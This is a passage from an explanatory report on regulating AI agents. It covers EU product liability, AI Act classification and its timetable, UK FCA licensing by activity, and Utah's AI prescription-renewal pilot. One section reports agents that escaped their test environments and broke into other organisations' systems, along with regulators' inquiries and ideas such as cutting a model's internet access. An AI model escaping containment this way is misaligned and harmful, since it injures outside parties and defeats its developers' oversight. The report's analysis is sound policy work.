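| A medicines database that the provider built in | Component, because the assistant cannot renew prescriptions safely without it | The assistant's provider and the database supplier |
| A taxi app that the customer connected | Probably not a component, if the provider only made the connection possible | The taxi app's maker, if its own software is defective |
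| A pharmacist who checks the order | Service outside the directive | Nobody; the customer must use national law, normally by proving fault |
| The customer's internet connection | Not a component | The provider, if the assistant becomes unsafe when the connection drops |

The difference between the first two rows could discourage providers from vetting connected services, because a provider that selects and tests a few takes responsibility for them, while one that lets customers connect anything may not. A court could still find the second provider's assistant defective for handling connected services badly.

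The failed payment made the customer miss two days of tablets, but the bank's service worked as the bank intended, so there was no faulty component. The customer would have to argue that the assistant was defective because it didn't check the savings account's notice period.

Even then, the directive would let the customer recover only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. It does not cover purely financial loss. If the missed tablets caused a stroke, the provider could be strictly liable, but if they caused only a cancellation fee and some worry, the customer would need some other claim.

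### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a breach of a duty of care caused the AI's harmful output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to the law-firm directory The Legal 500.

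IAPP's analysis calls the result a regulatory vacuum. If harm comes from the way a business deployed or configured a sound AI system, the victim must rely on national negligence law, which differs among the 27 member states. Harm from the same mistake by the same agent could therefore be compensated in one country but not in another. The analysis also argues that an AI system's results depend heavily on the skill of the people who train and operate it, as a service's do, and that strict liability for defects addresses only part of the problem.

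National negligence law still exists, and the Product Liability Directive has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions, so "vacuum" is too strong. Those rules help people who sue over a defective product. People harmed by a hospital's or bank's careless use of an agent get less help, and the withdrawn directive would have helped them most.

Italy is filling part of the gap itself. In June 2026, its government gave preliminary approval to draft decrees that would let victims see technical documentation, sue in their home court and claim directly from the defendant's insurer. Courts would presume causation where a company had breached its obligations under the EU's AI Act. If other countries write their own versions, victims will have more rights, but the differences between countries will probably grow.

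### Whether liability can replace classification in advance

Regulators might not need to classify agents beforehand if courts can compensate people whichever category an agent belongs to. This approach has some merit because a court already knows what went wrong and can examine only the relevant feature, whereas FDA has to predict which part of a stent will contribute most to its effect, often before anyone has good data. Epstein Becker Green expects judges to decide feature by feature and advises clients to treat AI as both a product and a service for now. A company that expects to pay for injuries also has a reason to test its agent before regulators require it.

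That incentive depends on victims noticing the harm and being able to sue. A customer whose assistant favours a more expensive seller may never notice the overpayment. Such financial losses are among the most likely results of letting software spend money, but the EU directive excludes them, and American tort law also generally limits claims for purely financial loss. Contract law may help if the provider broke a promise, though whether an agent's agreements bind the customer is a separate problem.

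Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate for agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that they harm third parties. A provider that took reasonable care would then owe no damages, and the victim would bear the loss. Strict liability could shift that loss to the provider, but it would not establish in advance whether the agent was safe enough to sell.

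Liability law also relies on safety regulation to define defects. Under the new EU directive, a court must presume a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Italy's proposed presumption likewise depends on a breach of the AI Act. Someone harmed by a medical agent could use such a presumption only if legislators had already set requirements for that kind of agent. The AI Act's most detailed requirements apply only to systems classified as high-risk.

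## How the EU AI Act applies product-safety rules to agents

The EU's AI Act takes its main method from product law. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider has to show that the system meets a set of requirements, much as a manufacturer does for a medical device. Late in the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Most agents run on such a model, so the Act can apply both to the agent as a system and to the model it runs on.

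*AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the lack of a separate category for agents as deliberate. Legislators defined AI systems by function so they would not have to rewrite the definition whenever the technology changed. In its published FAQ, the European Commission agrees that the existing definitions cover agents, but it calls its thinking about them "only preliminary".

### The classification steps

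Classifying an agent under the Act involves four questions:

1. Is it an AI system? Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.
2. Is it a regulated product or a safety component of one? Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if the product falls under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I and must undergo an independent assessment before sale.
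3. Does the provider intend it for a use listed in Annex III? These uses fall into eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, and a system intended for one of them is normally high-risk.
4. Does it run on a general-purpose model, and does that model pose "systemic risk"? If so, the model's provider has duties of its own.

The first question is easy, because software that plans a task and then books a taxi plainly has some autonomy and influences its environment. The second matters mainly for agents built into machinery, medical devices and similar products. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives the example of AI used in robot-assisted surgery. An assistant sold for everyday tasks would not normally be classed as high-risk at this step.

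Annex III matters more for most agents. It lists uses of AI and disregards how the system works, so two agents with the same design can have different duties. These examples come from a longer table in *AI Agents Under EU Law*:

| Agent | Typical work | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, drafts rejections | Yes |
| Accounting | Checks invoices and triggers payments | Only if it assesses creditworthiness |
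| Customer service | Answers questions and processes refunds | Only if it contributes to credit or insurance decisions |

Most of the high-risk uses in the table are decisions about people. An agent that scores loan applicants, for example, is high-risk even if it never handles money. The list of high-risk uses covers actions taken on people's behalf less well, although such actions are much of what makes agents new. An accounting agent could pay the same large invoice twice and still not count as high-risk.

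An agent that is not high-risk must still comply with the Act's bans, for example on harmful manipulation, and may have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The Act imposes few other requirements on it as a system. When the Commission prepared the original proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

The fourth question is independent of the other three. The Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, or if the Commission designates it. The Commission can consider the model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it. The provider of a model in either group must evaluate it, reduce any systemic risks and protect it against theft.

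A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and Gardhouse and colleagues report that providers who follow it are presumed to comply. These providers must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They must also test the model with the tools and software it would have in an agent. The provider of an assistant's underlying model may therefore have far heavier duties than the company selling the assistant.

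### Deciding what a general assistant is for

The Act classifies a general assistant by its intended purpose, which it defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. But the assistant's use depends on what each customer asks it to do after the sale, whereas a stent has one intended use, which the manufacturer knows before selling it.

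Gardhouse and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status by describing its agent's purpose as something outside Annex III, or whether authorities can look past that description to how people actually use the agent. If the provider's description determines the agent's status, agents could escape the high-risk rules much as NJOY's e-cigarettes escaped drug law.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, would make that harder. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. Keeping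 a human in the loop is not enough either, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the draft.

The hypothetical subscription assistant renews prescriptions, moves customers' own savings and books taxis, none of which appears to be an Annex III use. But its provider sells it for almost anything, and a café owner could ask it to rank job applicants, which is an Annex III use. Under the guidelines, that possibility could make the assistant high-risk, even for customers who never hire anyone. The provider could then avoid this classification by clearly stating in all its materials that recruitment and every other Annex III use are excluded. It could do so without anyone checking whether the assistant handles prescriptions safely, although that was the task that went wrong.

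The Commission's approach is still better than accepting any disclaimer, because it at least makes providers say what their agents are not for. But the guidelines are a draft and would not bind anyone even in final form, since only the European Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers also classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. They can put questions to those authorities or a Commission help desk, but the draft describes no binding procedure like the FDA's Request for Designation.

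### When a customer becomes the provider

The Act gives most duties for high-risk systems to the provider and fewer to the deployer. Under Article 25, another company can take on the provider's duties after the sale if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

If the assistant's provider has excluded recruitment but the café owner uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the owner may become the provider of a high-risk system, with a duty to manage its risks and document how it works. This makes some sense for a software firm that turns a general agent into a recruitment product, but a café owner has no realistic way to fulfil that duty.

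The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, is meant to help businesses in this position. The original provider must now give the new one technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this duty does not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt its system for a high-risk use. The same exclusion can therefore keep the assistant out of the high-risk category and leave the café owner without the information needed to comply. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify when merely using an agent counts as changing its purpose.

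The Act's division of duties also suits agents poorly when every firm keeps its original role. A deployer decides which accounts and tools an agent can use, so it may have more control over the agent's behaviour than anyone else. Yet Gardhouse and colleagues find that a deployer's duties for a high-risk system's performance go little beyond monitoring the system and keeping logs. The model's provider cannot foresee every risk that arises once another firm connects the model to its own tools. It must give that firm a "good understanding" of the model's abilities and limits, but general caveats may be enough to satisfy the Act.

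### Changes in behaviour after sale

The Act allows for some change in how a system behaves after sale, and the Commission expects providers of high-risk systems to anticipate it in their risk management. A "substantial modification" can require a new assessment of whether the system complies.

Reassessing a system when it changes works reasonably well for software updates, because someone decides to release each update and can record what changed. But an agent's behaviour can also change without an update, as it stores memories and responds to feedback. For example, a recruitment agent that learns from managers' interview choices might, over several months, start to rank people with career breaks lower. There would be no release date to prompt a reassessment, and it may be impossible to say when the agent stopped being the system the provider originally assessed.

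*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. That conclusion rules out selling a recruitment agent whose changes the provider cannot follow, but not every recruitment agent that learns. To keep changes traceable, a provider could limit what the agent remembers, log its decisions and regularly repeat the original tests.

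A provider that can trace the changes still needs a standard for judging them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy suits tasks with a correct answer, such as recognising an image, but is hard to define for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict. Consistency has the same problem because evaluators usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness. Robustness suits agents better, but the Act mostly connects it with technical faults, backups and shutdown mechanisms.

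Their main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude could find suppliers and manage stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better at Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at The Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a PlayStation. No component had failed, so a backup system would not have helped. The difference between the two offices also suggests that good performance in one setting is weak evidence of good performance in another. The sums were small, and the vending machine was not a high-risk system, but equally uneven performance would matter more in an agent that screens job applicants.

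Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, which suits agents better than a test before sale. But it applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by providing technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the article covers harms from interactions the provider did not foresee.

### Comparing the two analyses

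Both papers hold that the Act covers most agents and that its heaviest duties apply only to systems classified as high-risk. They differ more about what should happen next.

*AI Agents Under EU Law*, a compliance guide, advises providers to start with a complete inventory of what their agent does, which systems and data it uses, and whom it affects. The provider then works out which laws apply to each action, including data-protection and cybersecurity laws. For the subscription assistant, the assessment would include the pharmacy, the bank and the taxi app from the start, whereas the Act's own classification starts with the provider's description of the product. However, the inventory would need constant updating if customers can connect any account.

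The paper also relies on technical standards that were unfinished when it appeared in April 2026. These standards are meant to turn the Act's broad requirements into specifications engineers can follow. Most were confidential working drafts, so the paper bases its account of what they would have to contain on the Act. Its finding about drift is firmer than its expectations about the standards because that finding rests on the Act's requirements.

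Gardhouse and colleagues think better compliance will not be enough, because the Act focuses too much on individual models and systems, spreads responsibility across too many companies and relies on occasional checks where agents need continuing oversight. They rate the code of practice for general-purpose models more highly than the rules for high-risk systems, because it calls for open-ended testing and repeated reassessment. But they expect even the code to be better at stopping a single harmful action than at detecting an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy.

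They also concentrate on agents that are both high-risk and run on a model with systemic risk. The Act regulates these agents most heavily, so problems with them are stronger evidence of poor fit than problems with agents it barely regulates. But this focus makes their analysis less informative about the subscription assistant, whose provider may be able to avoid the high-risk category altogether by excluding high-risk uses.

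The two views are compatible. A recruitment agent's provider can and should follow the inventory method and improve its logs. The rules need to change for the assistant, because its provider could comply fully without anyone testing how the assistant combines a prescription with a bank transfer.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. It postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The main dates are now:

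| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans on AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
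| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products and their safety components (originally 2 August 2027) |

A company can therefore sell a recruitment agent today without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system sold before 2 August 2026 generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. An agent whose behavior drifts while its design stays the same might remain exempt even after that date.

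For now, the Commission's strongest powers apply to the models that agents are built on. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The unit responsible for evaluating models had only 36 people shortly before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

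### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The first major test of these powers concerns agents that were not working for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 that agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws partly on Euronews reporting.

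Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply, under its two research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reads this exemption narrowly, and the exemption would be hard to apply to a model that a company is preparing to sell. Article 2(8) is more useful to the companies because it excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. It does not cover testing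 in real-world conditions, but that limit seems to concern planned trials, and these agents were supposed to stay inside their test environments.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. He traces the difficulty to the Act's origins as "product legislation", which relies on concepts such as placing something on the market (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But a model can now harm outsiders before its developer places it on the market.

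The Commission maintains that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. Article 55 gives this position some support, because it requires those providers to assess risks that may come from a model's *development* as well as from its sale and use. That word would have little effect if the Act ignored everything before sale. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

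A second argument is that a company may put a system into service by using it internally. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that the Act applies from that point, or once people in the EU use the system's output. A developer that already relied on an agent for its own work could not easily claim that the agent had not yet entered service.

The outcome may therefore depend on what each company was doing with the model at the time. The Commission has a good case if the model was already on sale or in regular internal use. Its case is reasonable if the model went on sale later, since the provider should have managed the risks of developing it. Its case is weakest if the company tested a prototype and never released it, even though the prototype could do just as much damage to the organisations it broke into.

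The available remedies are also designed mainly for products on sale, so withdrawing a model from the market does not help if it was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out the safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems. This could prevent another escape, but the Commission would first have to establish that the Act allows it to impose such a requirement on a model still in testing.

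## How financial regulators license agents by the activity they perform

British financial law licenses businesses by what they do, whereas the EU's AI Act mostly classifies an agent by what its provider says it is for. A company that gives investment advice or makes payments for customers generally needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), whether it uses a human adviser, a website or an AI agent. The FCA can therefore regulate an agent's financial work without deciding whether the agent is a product or a service.

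### The perimeter test

Parliament sets the regulatory perimeter, and HM Treasury, the finance ministry, draws up the detailed list of activities that need authorisation. The FCA polices the perimeter and can recommend changes to it, but cannot make them.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, gives two conditions for a company to fall inside the regulatory perimeter. The company must carry on a listed activity involving a listed product, such as advising someone to buy shares. It must also do so "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The test is the same for any type of company, whether a bank, a technology firm or, in Mills's example, a dentist.

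The business condition also helps determine who needs the licence. Someone who sets up an agent at home to manage their own savings is not running a business, so they don't need one. A company that sells the same agent to thousands of customers may well need one.

The FCA's Consumer Duty requires an authorised company to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The company's senior managers are accountable for their own areas, and dissatisfied customers can usually complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A company that carries on a listed activity without authorisation or an exemption commits a criminal offence.

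### From information to payment

Suppose the customer of the invented subscription assistant asks it for help with money. The provider's legal position depends on the kind of help:

| What the assistant does | Likely position | Who needs authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how investment funds work | Outside the perimeter | Nobody |
| Lists funds with low fees | Usually guidance, which is outside, unless it amounts to a financial promotion | Usually nobody |
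| Recommends one fund because of the customer's income and debts | Financial advice | The assistant's provider, if it advises by way of business |
| Finds a loan and submits the application | Credit broking | The assistant's provider, as well as the lender |
| Sends money from the customer's bank account | Payment service | The assistant's provider, as well as the bank |

The provider can therefore come under financial regulation before its agent handles any money. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, places the threshold where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. That is a good rule of thumb for loans and payments, but a personal recommendation can be regulated advice even if the customer does the buying.

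The bank's and the lender's authorisations do not cover the invented assistant's provider. The provider could pass customers to a licensed broker instead of arranging loans itself, but introducing borrowers can also count as credit broking. The provider probably also needed authorisation before the assistant could move money out of savings to pay for the tablets, even though the provider never held the money.

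Advice is the hardest step to identify in a long conversation. A customer might spend weeks telling the assistant about a mortgage, a new baby and a fear of losing money, and then ask which fund is best. A stranger would get a general answer to that question, but the answer to this customer may draw on those details and so amount to a personal recommendation. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA accepts that these questions can be complex when a language model relies on personalised context.

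Another difficulty is that British payment rules are based on a person approving each payment. Natalie Lewis, a partner at the law firm Travers Smith, calls this the main obstacle to agent payments in the UK, according to FintecDaily's *Meta(META.US)个人AI助理Muse登陆英国惹恼金融业* (2026). Mills expects customers to give agents standing permission instead, with limits and a right to withdraw it. But if a customer lets the assistant spend up to £50 a week on medicines and it pays the wrong pharmacy, it is unclear whether the customer authorised that payment, even if the provider is licensed. Banks normally have to refund unauthorised payments.

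### What the FCA expects of firms and technology companies

The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026, the day Meta launched its Muse assistant in Britain. The document covers regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

The FCA says a business needs authorisation if its agent performs a regulated activity, even if the business is called a technology provider. Labels therefore matter much less here than in the e-cigarette case, where NJOY stayed outside drug law by making no therapeutic claims. It also expects AI providers to state the limits of their models' financial information clearly and consistently, and to back those disclaimers with operational safeguards.

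The FCA warns that some products will need authorisation at launch and that others will come to need it as they change. A shopping assistant might need it once its provider adds a feature for paying directly from a bank account. The provider chooses when to release that feature, so it can apply for authorisation first. Applying in time is harder when customers cause the change by connecting a new account or asking for something the provider did not expect. The FCA plans to keep assessing how services change, but a provider will usually know about a new use long before the FCA does. The provider can reduce the risk of unauthorised activity by blocking regulated tasks until it has permission.

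Meta seems to have done something similar with Muse, whose British version cannot yet access financial or banking information, according to FintecDaily. Meta says it is talking to regulators about offering those functions lawfully. The regulatory perimeter has apparently influenced the product without any enforcement action.

The FCA had less influence over testing. Its head of innovation, Colin Payne, said that Meta had declined a request to test Muse jointly before the launch (Stenlund, 2026, *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*). The FCA presumably had little basis for insisting on a test while Muse performed no regulated activity.

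Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that authorised firms and their senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations when they use AI, and Albu confirms that this includes AI bought from a third party. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and how to control them in real time. This gives the FCA a clear party to hold responsible, but the firm may have to answer for a model that it cannot fully inspect and that the supplier can change. Mills found no firm that wanted to replace senior managers' accountability, though many were still working out how to comply as they automated more decisions.

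Firms must also prepare for customers who bring their own agents. A bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions. The FCA followed this with examples of good and poor practice on 30 November. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA said agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

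Banks do not want to pay for failures alone. David Postings, head of the industry association UK Finance, argues that a technology platform should pay its share if a fraud starts there and its AI helps complete the transaction. *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), a speech by the FCA's chief executive, gives some support for this. It reports that Britain lost almost £1.3 billion to payment fraud in the previous year, and that two-thirds of authorised fraud cases, in which criminals trick victims into paying, came through social media and messaging platforms. But these figures cover payment fraud in general, so they are weak evidence about how often agents will cause losses.

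### How far the perimeter should reach

The Mills Review treats general-purpose chatbots as largely outside the regulatory perimeter, even though some of their answers resemble personal advice. A company that charges for a general assistant might argue that it is not in the business of giving financial advice, but it is unclear how far that argument would succeed. According to the review's research, about 26% of consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few know that they may have no formal route to compensation.

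Authorised firms complain that this puts them at a disadvantage to chatbots. Under rules on "targeted support", firms can recommend options designed for groups of customers with common characteristics, but a recommendation based on one person's circumstances counts as full advice. A chatbot can base its recommendation on everything a customer has told it and may face no equivalent rules. Mills also worries that referral fees and paid placement could become established around such chatbots before regulators adapt their oversight.

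The Mills Review, published in July 2026, first recommends that the FCA study general-purpose AI outside the perimeter within three to six months. The study would cover how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and how the business condition applies. The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or keep the current approach. The FCA's November expectations explain the current perimeter but do not change it.

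For the longer term, Mills suggests that the FCA seek stronger powers over companies it does not authorise. One option builds on the Designated Activities Regime. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* describes this regime as bringing specific activities within FCA rules even where the provider is not otherwise regulated. The Treasury currently decides which activities to designate. Mills would also let the FCA directly use powers that the CMA already has under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, and would extend the FCA's powers over critical suppliers, such as cloud companies, to cover more than systemic risks.

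Regulators have good reasons not to require a licence for every chatbot that discusses money. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional regulated advice. If a provider needed a licence before its chatbot could discuss pensions, it might make the chatbot refuse, and people who cannot afford an adviser would lose the most. Mills had not seen technology firms trying to enter finance as a core business, and warned against rushing to write rules.

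The industry body UK Finance (2025) also opposed premature regulation of agents and wanted any intervention to target "specific points of genuine uncertainty". By December 2026 Postings was calling for regulators and the government to settle who is responsible immediately, before business models became entrenched. The positions are compatible if liability is one of the uncertain points, though banks have an obvious interest in sharing liability.

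Mills also considers letting authorised firms give more individual help through AI once the technology makes fewer errors. That would reduce their disadvantage but would not help people who rely on an unregulated chatbot. A designated activity looks like a better way to address paid recommendations. The FCA could require any assistant that recommends financial products to disclose what sellers pay its provider, without requiring the provider to become a licensed financial adviser.

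### Four regulators and one assistant

Financial rules cover only part of what an assistant like Muse does, so the FCA works with three other authorities in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The CMA enforces consumer and competition law, the Information Commission (until recently the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates telecoms and online safety.

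The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal agents and how its four regulators will work together. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter from the four regulators to the Chancellor and three other ministers. Some developers had approached the regulators early, but the regulators complained in the letter that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

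Muse launched in Britain eight days later. The ICO, the CMA and the FCA each published a statement within hours, according to *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026). The CMA had been talking to Meta for several weeks, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers (CMA, 2026). The CMA probably had more success than the FCA because consumer law already applied to Muse, while FCA authorisation depends on a listed activity. The regulators also created a single form for people to report their experiences with agents, so customers do not have to work out which authority is responsible.

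The forum has around 20 staff and can publish joint positions, coordinate research and offer companies informal advice across the four regimes. According to *DRCF* (Rijo, 2026), it is voluntary, makes no rules and takes no enforcement decisions. Because it also cannot direct its members, it cannot assign Muse to a lead regulator, as FDA's Office of Combination Products can assign a stent to a lead centre, and it cannot settle a dispute if two members make conflicting demands.

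In December 2021 a House of Lords committee proposed giving the forum a basis in statute, an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between its members. The government refused in March 2022, arguing that this might "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability". That concern is reasonable, because Parliament would find it harder to hold the FCA responsible for a decision that another body had imposed. But without that power in the forum, the members must resolve their conflicts themselves, which may take a long time.

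For the invented assistant, the forum's membership is a bigger problem than its lack of powers. None of the four members regulates pharmacies or taxis, so binding powers over its members would not have brought those parts of the assistant's work under review. Loosemore also points out that no senior figure in government had published a position on how agents should use public services on behalf of citizens.

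### Strengths and limits of the activity test

An activity test suits a technology that changes quickly, because recommending a fund is still advice even if next year's assistant works on entirely different principles. The FCA can look at what an agent does for customers and which company does it as a business, without a theory of what an agent is.

The test covers only activities on the list. Rathi says that buy now, pay later, a form of short-term credit offered at checkout, took about six years to enter the perimeter. He adds that the FCA intervened earlier by other means, but that legislation "will never keep up" with technology. Agents may well produce new activities faster than lenders did. For example, an assistant that renegotiates phone bills and cancels subscriptions could greatly affect a household's finances without performing any activity that needs FCA authorisation.

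To offer everything in the table, the provider of a general agent would also need authorisation for investment advice, credit broking and payment services, each with its own rules. A company of Meta's size can afford these authorisations, but a start-up might drop the features. The provider might also have to satisfy authorities outside finance, including those that license clinical work.

Authorisation might not have prevented the missed tablets. If the assistant's provider had been authorised for payments, the FCA could have asked why the assistant overlooked the savings account's notice period, since a failed payment is a foreseeable harm. That would have been better than having only the bank and the pharmacy to examine. But the FCA would have had little reason to check whether the assistant ordered medicines early enough to allow for a failed payment.

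The FCA authorises and supervises mainly firm by firm, but some risks come from many agents acting at once. Mills describes a future in which agents continually move customers' money to get better deals, which could change how banks price savings accounts. A bank could lose deposits quickly even if every provider were authorised and every transfer benefited the customer. Mills wants the FCA to use its own AI tools to look for such patterns across firms, because no single firm can see them.

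## Medical AI as a device or as a practitioner

A company that gives financial advice in Britain needs the same permission whether a person or an AI agent does the work. No single authority could apply such a rule to American medicine, because the FDA, a federal agency, regulates medical devices, while each state licenses the people who practise medicine there. This division caused little trouble while devices could not question a patient and decide on a treatment. AI systems in Utah now do both, and nobody has settled whether they are devices or practitioners.

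### Software as a medical device

FDA classifies a program as "software as a medical device" if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease without being part of a physical device. A program that looks for tumours in CT scans is a typical example. The maker specifies the task, and FDA asks for more evidence when the risk is higher. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools under this framework, mostly for narrow tasks.

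The 21st Century Cures Act, which also put the definition of primary mode of action into statute, excludes some decision-support software from the device definition. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional.
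- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that shows a doctor the relevant guideline can qualify, but one that advises patients directly cannot, because no professional reviews its reasoning before the patient acts.

General medical chatbots fit the device framework poorly. Bressman (2026) points out in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that a single generative model can interpret laboratory results, work out doses and counsel patients, whereas the FDA's methods suit software with a finite set of tasks. By April 2026 the FDA had not authorised any generative model as a device, which Bressman attributes partly to the Cures Act's exclusions and partly to companies' efforts to avoid device status.

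### Practising without a licence

To get a state licence, a doctor must complete an accredited degree, pass national examinations and train under supervision. A state board can later suspend or revoke the licence. A complaint of unlicensed practice, such as the one in Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI, does not depend on the quality of the work.

Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, the chatbot company in the Garcia case, for unlicensed practice. Licensing law may suit such a case better than device law, because a company that sells its characters as entertainment has declared no medical purpose. But a court may have to decide whether software that talks like a professional is practising a profession, and whether the company is responsible if it is. Even if the state won, it would still be unclear how a company could obtain a licence for software.

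### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah avoided that problem by agreeing not to enforce part of its licensing law. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. In October 2025 the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company that markets its software as an AI doctor. The software has been renewing prescriptions since January 2026. It can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances.

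The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The division promises not to take action over unlicensed practice for renewals that follow the agreement, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, but the terms do not give the AI a medical licence. Patients can still sue. Doctronic must obtain any federal permits it needs, so Utah left the company to deal with the FDA.

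A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks a national prescription database, Surescripts, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health.
4. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

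Under the original plan, doctors would check renewals for the first 250 patients before a pharmacy received them, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients after it did. They would then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later made the first phase stricter, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can move to the second phase.

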